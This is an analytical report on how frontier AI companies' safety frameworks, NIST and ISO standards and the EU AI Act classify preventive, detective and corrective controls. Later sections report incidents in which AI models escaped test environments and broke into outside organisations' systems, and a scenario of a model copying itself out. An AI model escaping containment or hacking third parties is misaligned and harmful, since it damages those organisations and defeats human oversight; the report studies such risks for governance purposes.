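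Withdrawing a model, like banning an account, is at best a corrective control for the misuse that prompted it and a preventive control for further misuse through the company's own service. Once a company has published the weights, withdrawal cannot prevent further misuse, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. Google DeepMind allows weights to be released openly where it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. For such a model, the review before release has to prevent misuse that a withdrawal might otherwise have stopped.

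The thin coverage of corrective controls is partly justified. OpenAI selects its main risk areas partly because their harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A company cannot undo an epidemic by switching off a model, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on prevention. But this reasoning applies much less to the events that come before the final harm. A company can cut off an intruder who has not yet reached the weights, restore code that a model has sabotaged, or take a model offline within hours of learning that a jailbreak is spreading. These actions correct the earlier event and may still prevent the final harm.

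Responding to an incident depends on people who know what to do and have the authority to do it. OpenAI's required security practices include incident response and procedures for undoing faulty changes to its systems, which are probably the clearest corrective commitments in the three frameworks. But these cover the company's infrastructure, and there is no similar procedure for a released model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI also gave lower priority to safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, which shows whether a safeguard can fail but not whether staff can act quickly after it has failed.

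### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted every best practice found in its peers' frameworks would score 52 percent, 17 percentage points above the highest scorer. The remaining 48 points would need commitments that no company had yet made in full.

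These percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and a score of 35 percent does not mean that a company has dealt with about a third of the risk. SaferAI also points out that it scores written commitments, not practice. A company may do less than it has promised, or more. OpenAI, for example, introduced an alignment evaluation that can block the internal use of a model, which its 2025 framework does not specify.

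After the assessment, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with the rewritten policy in February 2026 and Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 in April, so neither company's score describes its current framework. Google DeepMind's new thresholds and higher security levels might raise its score. The effect on Anthropic's score is harder to guess, because the company added regular Risk Reports but gave up its unconditional promise to pause.

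## Which kinds of control do the NIST and ISO standards for AI ask for?

The companies' safety frameworks name at least some of the safeguards the companies intend to use. The general standards for AI name far fewer, because most of these standards concern how an organisation manages risk. A management standard sets out what an organisation must decide, whom it must put in charge, what it must record and when it must review all this. A control acts on the system or on the people who use it. In the earlier example of supplier payments, a management standard might require the company to decide how much fraud it can tolerate, appoint someone to manage the risk and document both decisions. The company could do all of this and still pay false invoices, because none of these steps stops a payment the way the second signature does.

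Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, separates four things that people often conflate. A governance objective is a goal, such as accountability, and is not itself a control. A technical control is a mechanism that serves the goal, such as an approval step or a log. A runtime guardrail is a technical control that intervenes while the system is running, by allowing, refusing, delaying, escalating or changing an action. It is preventive for any action it refuses. Assurance evidence, such as an audit trail, shows which controls exist and whether they worked.

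### NIST's four functions

NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI, including both banks with credit-scoring models and frontier developers. NIST is revising version 1.0 but has not yet replaced it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would have little effect on the mix of preventive and detective controls.

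NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 desired outcomes, called subcategories, under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST does not label them by type of control. It names types of control only once, in a passage on the options open to managers: "compensating, detective, deterrent, directive, and recovery controls". The list omits preventive controls, probably by accident, since NIST writes about preventing risks elsewhere in the Core.

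Govern covers policies, roles, training and culture. Its subcategories include an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) and executive responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3). These governance measures fit none of the three types, but a control can fail without them, for example when nobody knows who has the authority to switch a system off. Govern 6.2, which covers contingency processes for failures in high-risk data or systems from outside suppliers, comes closest to a corrective control.

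Map is about understanding the system and its setting. The organisation documents the intended purpose (Map 1.1), its tolerance for risk (Map 1.5) and the controls on each component (Map 4.2). A list of controls is not itself a control, but NIST expects this work to inform an initial decision on whether to go ahead, and a decision not to build a system prevents all the harm it would have done.

Most of the Measure function is detective. Under Measure 2.4, organisations should monitor the behaviour of a system in production, which happens after the fact unless something can intervene before an output or action takes effect. Under Measure 3.3, they should give users and affected communities ways to report problems, which is a detective control, and to appeal against outcomes, which may be corrective if the appeal succeeds.

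Measure 2.6 goes further by calling for the organisation to demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe, can fail safely and has residual risk within the organisation's tolerance. Under Manage 1.1, someone determines whether development or deployment should proceed. Together, these amount to a deployment gate, which is a preventive control. But NIST does not set the level of risk that should block deployment, or state that anyone must follow a decision not to proceed.

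The Manage function contains most of the corrective outcomes. Manage 2.3 covers response to and recovery from a previously unknown risk. Manage 2.4 asks for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. Like withdrawing a model, these actions are at best corrective for what has already happened and preventive for what would have followed. Manage 4.1 combines monitoring after deployment with override, incident response and recovery, so it is both detective and corrective.

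Under Manage 1.3, an organisation can also choose to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, even a high-priority one. The framework allows an organisation to accept a risk and document the decision, but doing so doesn't make a harmful event less likely.

NIST's more recent work leans towards detection and correction. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST says the proof supports moving to a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. Such a model would depend heavily on how quickly updates follow detection, and the AI RMF sets no time limit for this.

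### NIST's more specific documents

The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released in July 2024, applies the four functions to models that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. One is to install content filters that prevent harmful output. NIST says these filters may flag problematic inputs and outputs, so this action can be preventive or detective. Another action, which is detective, is to monitor generated content in real time and alert a person to deviations. A third is to have a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The profile is more concrete than the AI RMF, but its actions are still suggestions.

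NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) comes closest to the companies' own frameworks. "Dual-use" models are those that people could use to cause serious harm as well as for useful purposes. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, issued the second public draft in January 2025, and NIST was still calling the document a draft in late 2026. The guidance has seven objectives. Protecting the model from theft is mainly preventive, and measuring the risk of misuse is detective. Making sure that the developer has managed the risk before deployment is a gate. Collecting and responding to information about misuse after deployment is both detective and corrective. The other three objectives, on anticipating misuse, planning and transparency, are governance measures.

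NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) follows the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework, so it covers protection, detection, response and recovery. It deals with attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI for defence. It would help a developer protect its model weights, but it is not a guide to stopping users from asking a model for help with a weapon. The preliminary draft of December 2025 appears to be the latest version. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

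The control overlays are more technical. Each overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, for a particular kind of system. The catalogue includes preventive controls such as access enforcement, detective controls such as log review, and corrective controls such as system recovery. The project is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The new name therefore does not indicate how capable the systems are.

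The overlays are also unfinished. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for one use case, organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI. It assumes that the organisation already has SP 800-53's "moderate" set of controls in place, so an organisation without them would lack the security controls that the AI safeguards build on. NIST has also proposed, "resources pending", an overlay for AI developers that would map the catalogue to the practices in AI 800-1. This overlay would probably matter most to frontier companies.

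Corrective controls have had less attention than preventive or detective ones. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed gaps in preparing for and responding to AI incidents, including harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on incident response, explore new resources for model developers and clarify who is responsible for what.

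### ISO/IEC 42001 and its list of controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are sets of policies and procedures. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) compares it to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. Unlike the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 has formal requirements, and an organisation can hire an outside body to certify that it meets them.

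Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine headings, from policies and internal organisation to data, use and suppliers. The organisation chooses the controls it needs to treat its risks, compares its choice with Annex A and justifies what it has included or left out, so a certificate does not mean all 38 controls are in place.

ISO uses "control" for any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, including a policy or a process. Unlike ISO/IEC 27002, ISO/IEC 42001 does not label its controls as preventive, detective or corrective. The table applies the classification rule to a representative set of controls.

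| Annex A control | What the organisation must do | Type under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (A.5.2) | Set up a process for assessing consequences for people and society | None; part of a preventive gate if a bad result can stop deployment |
| Event logging (A.6.2.8) | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Detective |
| Data quality (A.7.4) | Define requirements for data and ensure that the data meet them | Preventive for the use of unsuitable data, if the organisation rejects what fails |
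| Incident communication (A.8.4) | Have a plan for telling users about incidents | None as a plan; corrective if a warning lets users limit the damage |
| Intended use (A.9.4) | Ensure that people use the system as intended | None if it is only a policy; preventive if technical limits enforce it |
| Roles and responsibilities (A.3.2) | Define and assign them | None |

Only logging has a clear type as written, and it is detective. Most of the others become controls in the narrower sense only if the organisation adds something, such as a software limit or a person who can refuse. To meet A.9.4 on intended use, for example, a hospital might tell its staff to use a diagnostic model only on adults, or it might have the software reject any scan from a child. An auditor could reasonably accept either, although staff can ignore the instruction.

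ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document on AI risk management from the same year, helps explain why detection has no obvious place in this approach. It builds on ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The ways to treat a risk include avoiding the activity, removing the source of the risk, changing the likelihood of an event, changing its consequences, sharing the risk and retaining it. Changing the likelihood corresponds roughly to prevention, and changing the consequences to correction. Detection is not a separate treatment. Apart from any deterrent effect, a log changes neither the likelihood nor the consequences of an event until someone acts on it.

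### Compliance without a working control

Koch argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework and still deploy an AI agent without meaningful runtime controls. He worked from public descriptions of the ISO standards and did not analyse them clause by clause, but the wording of Annex A supports his argument. A company could adopt an AI policy, assess impacts, assign roles, keep logs and write a plan for communicating incidents, and still have an agent that sends money to anyone who asks.

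Saparning (2026) argues more broadly in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. ISO certification, he argues, shows only that the organisation followed the right procedures. This is slightly unfair to NIST, since Manage 1.1 does ask for a decision on deployment. Saparning's real objection is that this decision has no threshold and no legal force. He proposes scoring each deployment on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and refusing permission if any score is below a level set for the jurisdiction and field. But he defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily unless someone inverted the scale. Even with that correction, the rule would apply only to the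 decision to deploy and would not block anything an approved system did later.

There is little direct evidence on how often compliance fails to produce a working control. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) approached the question with a simulation in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*. They gave GPT-5.5 the AI RMF and had it respond as one of four people at a lender, from a senior executive to the person who runs the system. The lender used either a conventional credit-risk model or a language model that helps staff assess loans. Each response dealt with one of three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. They ran each combination five times, and a language model scored the 120 responses.

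The simulated staff generally had no trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own jobs. They had more trouble getting the results to someone with the authority to change the system, and getting corrections back to the people who had to carry them out. Risk plausibly fell only when the work had improved the lender's ability to govern the system and the framework fully fitted that system, and even then not always. The framework fitted the scoring model better than the assistant, whose risks depended on how far staff relied on it. The study is mainly useful for identifying a likely point of failure between the person who sees a problem and the person who can act on it. It can't establish how often real lenders fail in this way, because both the staff and the scorer were language models.

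Defenders of the standards can reply that the generality is deliberate, because a single standard for hospitals, banks and AI laboratories could hardly specify a particular filter. NIST states that its actions are not a checklist and invites organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them. It designs the overlays to work alongside an organisation's existing security programme. *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that frontier developers begin with functions like NIST's. It also recommends that they develop a detailed model of the AI life cycle and databases of attackers' techniques, which would show where particular safeguards are missing.

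Koch accepts much of this reply. He agrees that some requirements, such as fairness, need human judgement and would lose their meaning if written as fixed rules in software. He would use runtime guardrails only when the system can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear and a later review would come too late. He would handle other requirements through the system's design, human review or audits.

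The reply is a good defence of the standards themselves, but it doesn't justify citing compliance as evidence that a particular harm has become less likely. If the standards work only when paired with technical controls, a company that makes a safety claim should name those controls, and the certificate adds little to the claim without them.

### From a log to a block

Event logging illustrates how much an organisation has to add. Koch's example is an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders for a company. Suppose that the harmful event is an order to a supplier the company has not approved. ISO/IEC 42001 has the company decide when to keep logs, at least while the agent is in use, and Measure 2.4 has it monitor the agent in production. Neither would stop the order. To get from there to a control that does, the company has to add five things:

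1. **A specification of the log.** The company decides which events to record and in what detail. Koch suggests recording who acted, which tools the agent called and with what inputs, the results, and any decision under a policy. This gives investigators something to read after a bad order.
2. **A detector.** A program compares the supplier in each order with the approved list and flags a mismatch. The control is still detective, because the order has gone out.
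3. **An earlier check.** The company moves the comparison to the point where the agent asks to use the ordering tool. The program now sees an attempted order, and there is still time to stop it.
4. **A binding decision.** The software refuses to send the order, or holds it until a person approves. The agent must also have no other way of placing one, so the company limits its credentials and tools. At this step, the control becomes preventive.
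5. **An owner and a test.** Someone keeps the approved list up to date and handles exceptions, and someone tries to place forbidden orders to see whether the software stops them. The log is useful again here as evidence that the block worked.

Koch writes the finished control as κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. With the example's values in parentheses, a is who acts (the agent), x is the action (creating a purchase order), r is the resource it affects (the supplier's record), φ is the condition (the supplier is on the approved list), δ is the decision (allow or deny), ε is the evidence to keep (a signed record of the decision), and o is the accountable owner (the procurement department). The logging requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 supplies part of ε and leaves the company to work out the rest. Koch also permits "log-only" as a value of δ, so a company could complete the whole formula and still have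 only a detective control.

Mavračić proposes putting such rules into a "policy card", a machine-readable file that accompanies an agent. It specifies what to log, which detectors and thresholds to use, and whether to allow an action, deny it or escalate it to a person. A validator checks that the file is complete and consistent, for example that the company keeps its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. The shortest interval the format permits is one day, which is adequate for an audit but too long to stop an order that takes a second to send. A valid card also does not prove that anything enforces it, so the company still needs software that reads the "deny" rule and refuses the action.

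SP 800-53 could supply some of the missing parts. Its moderate set of controls, which the draft overlay assumes is already in place, includes logging, log review and automatic alerts. Automatic action to end a suspicious event is optional and outside that set, so a company that relied on monitoring alone could stop at the second step and still meet the set's monitoring requirements. The set also includes access enforcement and least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. Either could block the order without a detector if the company had written its access rules with the agent in mind.

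## Which kinds of control does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act is law, unlike the NIST and ISO standards. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. A company that develops either and supplies it in the EU is a "provider", even if the company is based elsewhere.

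The Act requires providers to put safeguards on their own systems and models, and it gives public authorities the power to supervise providers and act against them. These two layers of control need to be classified separately, because a law can require a company to block harmful requests without giving the regulator any way to block a harmful model. For the duties on companies, the classification should apply to the safeguard a company would have if it complied, since a legal duty, like a company policy, is not itself a control.

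### Duties for high-risk systems

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts. The table classifies the Act's prohibitions and the main duties of providers of high-risk systems. The harmful event is a hiring program unfairly rejecting an applicant, unless the table names another.

| Article | What the Act requires | Type under the rule |
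|---|---|---|
| 5, prohibited practices | Nobody may supply or use AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring | Preventive for the prohibited use |
| 9, risk management | Identify risks, reduce them and test the system before sale | None as a process; the resulting measures are mainly preventive |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Detective |
| 14, human oversight | Let a person understand, override and stop the system | Preventive if the person acts before the rejection takes effect; otherwise corrective |
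| 15, robustness and security | Make the system withstand errors and attacks | Mixed |
| 20, corrective action | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Corrective; preventive for later applicants |
| 43, conformity assessment | Check the system against the requirements before sale | Preventive for the sale of a system that fails them |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Detective |
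| 73, incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Detective |

Article 9 comes closest to a preference for prevention. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then control the risks they cannot remove, and give the necessary information to the organisations that use the system.

Human oversight is harder to classify because Article 14 mostly concerns what a person must be able to do. A recruiter might review each rejection before a hiring program sends it, which is a preventive control, or only be able to reverse rejections afterwards, which is a corrective one. Both arrangements could probably satisfy the article. The Act sets a stricter, preventive rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Except in some police and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two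 people have separately confirmed it.

Article 15 includes all the types of control in one requirement. Where appropriate, security measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as tampering with the training data. The article does not specify the balance between these types.

The conformity assessment is a deployment gate, but most providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses carry it out themselves. A company that sells a hiring program, for example, usually decides whether its own program passes, and takes legal responsibility for that decision. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an independent body, and regulated products follow the procedures for those products.

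A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action, so the report is the detective part of the required response.

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble attributes the changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm White & Case's *EU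 AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 9 to 20. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they also concern high-risk systems and will presumably have little effect before the new dates.

### Prohibitions that depend on safeguards

The prohibitions in Article 5 do apply. The original ones, which have applied since February 2025, include social scoring, some forms of manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

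The new prohibition covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator can therefore comply by installing safeguards that reliably prevent such output and, where necessary, correct it. To be adequate, preventive measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material being produced. A provider that can show only that it detects offending images after they are generated would probably fail this test.

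However, not all the measures that the European Parliament and Council list for preventing such material are preventive. Data cleaning, refusal training and filters that withhold an image are preventive. Abuse detection is detective unless it triggers a block in time, and "notice and action", where someone reports an image and the provider responds, is corrective for that image. The Act therefore makes a product's legality depend on prevention but uses the word more loosely than the classification rule does.

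### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 gives providers of these models four further duties:

- **Evaluate the model**, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. This is detective by itself.
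- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks.** The mitigation can be of any type.
- **Track and report serious incidents** and possible corrective measures. The reporting is detective.
- **Protect the model and its physical infrastructure** with adequate cybersecurity. This is mainly preventive against theft.

The second duty could in principle cover anything from a blocking classifier to a weekly review of flagged accounts. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives more detail, and providers can sign it to help show compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025. They note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

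Signatories agree to assess a model fully before they place it on the market, at a minimum. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers of capability, and go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk meets those criteria. If it doesn't, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, or, as necessary, restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall it. This is a preventive control with a corrective option, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not promise that corrective option in their frameworks. As in those frameworks, the company judges whether the risk is acceptable.

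The Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations. In the table, the harmful event is either a user getting serious help with a weapon or a model causing serious damage on its own.

| Example in the Code | Type under the rule |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Preventive |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs | Preventive if the filter blocks; detective if it only flags |
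| Training the model to refuse requests | Preventive |
| Staged access, for instance to vetted users first | Preventive for misuse by people without access |
| Tools that help other actors reduce the risk | Support for somebody else's control |
| Techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees | Preventive if they constrain the model; otherwise evidence about a control |
| Identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring for AI agents | Mixed |
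| Emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning transparent or stopping it from subverting other safeguards | Transparent reasoning is detective; stopping subversion is preventive |

Most of these controls are preventive or can be made so, but signatories need not use any particular one. The controls they choose must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. This is probably the most useful requirement in the chapter, because a filter that works only on users who don't try to evade it would not meet it. But the Code sets no minimum recall and no maximum rate of successful attacks, so the provider has to decide what is robust enough. The requirement also does not specify whether controls must be preventive or detective, so a monitoring system that attackers cannot easily evade could satisfy it without blocking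 anything.

A signatory must name the attackers its security safeguards are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The measures against theft of the model's weights include limiting access to them, which is a preventive control, and monitoring that access, which is a detective control. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

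Signatories also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. They use it to explain why they consider the risk acceptable, state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and describe the safeguards. For the most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months. The AI Office can use the report to notice weak controls, although the report is not itself a control.

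The incident deadlines in the Code are similar to those in Article 73, with one addition that matters for frontier AI:

| Serious incident | Initial report due after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

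Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The five-day period for reporting a theft starts only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a provider with poor monitoring could report the theft months late and still meet the deadline. Even a report filed within five days of the theft may come after the thief has used the stolen weights.

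### OpenAI's version of the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarizes the framework that the Code requires, and also serves as the company's framework under California's frontier AI law. Its threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

OpenAI's condition for deploying a model matches the Code's fairly closely. Before deployment, OpenAI assesses the model against risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It deploys the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, after additional measures if necessary. As the Code requires, OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable and when that justification might fail.

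The legal document is much less specific about the safeguards behind the gate. Its section on safety mitigations commits OpenAI to "appropriate" ones but does not name refusal training or automatic blocking. The techniques it does name are detective controls for finding out whether more safeguards are needed, and include threat intelligence, automated detection, human review and investigations after launch. The document says that OpenAI intends to prevent unacceptable risk and describes how it would look for problems, but does not explain how it would stop a harmful answer. The Preparedness Framework does give blocking and refusals as examples of safeguards.

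Detection is most prominent for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run a covert political campaign. OpenAI has set no tiers for this risk and argues that monitoring after deployment may address it better than evaluations beforehand. The argument has some merit, because a single post may be harmless and the campaign may become visible only across many accounts. But the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and a company cannot easily show before release that a risk is acceptable if it mainly plans to look for it afterwards.

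OpenAI is more specific about incidents and security. Its staff investigate incidents, contain them where necessary and address their causes, which combines detection with correction. This is broader than the incident response in the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI still does not mention withdrawing a model. It also lists preventive security measures, including encrypted weights, approval by several people, and sandboxes with restricted outward connections. Two months after OpenAI published this list, its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

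### No approval before release

A provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, even one with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks once the model meets the criteria for systemic risk or the provider knows that it will. Under the Code, the provider must finalise its framework at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office access within five business days. The Model Report is due by the time of release, though in some cases the full version can follow up to 15 business days later. The provider does not have to wait for a reply to any of these documents before releasing the model.

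The company decides whether to deploy a general-purpose model, and the regulator's routine control is detective. The AI Office may not see the detailed argument for a model's safety until the day people start using it. A medicines regulator that must approve a drug before sale has a preventive control, because the drug stays off the market unless the regulator approves it. The AI Office instead has to notice a problem with a model and act on it.

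In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council create a limited exception for AI systems. If a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission is responsible for carrying it out before the system goes on sale. The Commission therefore has a pre-market check on some products built on a model, but not on the model itself.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

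The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers include all three types of control, but most apply after a problem has appeared.

Several of the Act's controls are detective. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' access. This disables one detective control to protect another, since a provider that could watch the tests might learn how to pass them. The AI Office has also opened a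 channel for whistleblowers, and a scientific panel of 60 experts supports its work.

The Commission can take corrective action based on what it finds. It can ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine does not repair damage, but it may deter the company and its competitors. The procedure takes time, and a provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

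The Act's main preventive power is for emergencies. Before opening formal proceedings, the European Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. An order issued before release is a preventive control for any harm from the model's use in the EU. But the Commission has to learn of the danger in time, and the Model Report may arrive too late. A whistleblower or an earlier evaluation might be a more likely source of warning.

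### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The OpenAI case concerns the Hugging Face break-in, and the Anthropic case concerns a Claude model that gained access to three organisations during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. It was asking providers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break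 out of, which is a preventive control.

The Commission had not begun formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

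The companies have a serious legal argument, which some lawyers accept, that the Act does not cover either incident because both happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes as covering models used for "research, development or prototyping activities". Article 2(8)'s exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

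Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run. The provider's obligations apply throughout that life cycle. According to another law firm's analysis, Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines also count a model as being on the market without public release if it is used internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

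In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they never released it. She discusses the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI found that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role". The research exemption seems strongest for a model that a company uses only for research. It is much weaker for a model that the company later sold, since the safety assessment before release should have covered its behaviour in testing, and weaker still for one already on sale at the time of the test. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission may focus on the assessment and not on the hack.

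OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is already fairly narrow in scope. It applies to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. If the Act's exemption covers everything before release, the Act does not require a company to isolate a dangerous model while testing it. The Commission's emergency power would also be weaker during that period, because it depends on a breach of the Act and a company could commit few breaches before release.

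## Do companies' claims of reduced risk rest mainly on detection?

The EU's rules and the companies' own frameworks largely let each company decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Companies defend these decisions in published reports that usually cite many safeguards. If the defence depends on blocking harmful answers and actions, readers mainly need to know how often the blocking fails. They also need to know whether anyone can act in time when the defence depends on noticing those answers and actions afterwards.

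### Opposing readings

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies concentrate on prevention, in which he includes capability evaluations, deployment gates and limits on use. In his view, the policies implicitly assume that these measures will work, and they lack a plan, shared with governments, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure, for what to do if they fail. In one of his scenarios, a model copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. The people who have to respond might then be discussing such a situation with each other for the first time.

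Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each organisation would file in advance what it would do in a given scenario. He blames the gap on incentives, since the company that prepares bears the cost and everyone shares the benefit. He does not argue for less prevention, which he thinks still matters most when the stakes are existential, and he acknowledges that companies monitor their models after release, so his complaint is mainly about coordinated correction. He also credits the companies with firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but this is out of date because Anthropic's commitment to delay now depends on its competitors.

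*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, ends a discussion of ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by saying that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations". In that context, the remark need not contradict him. The Forum also explains why developers don't depend on those methods. Filtering the training data can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may still work out something dangerous from harmless facts. A little further training may also restore what unlearning removed.

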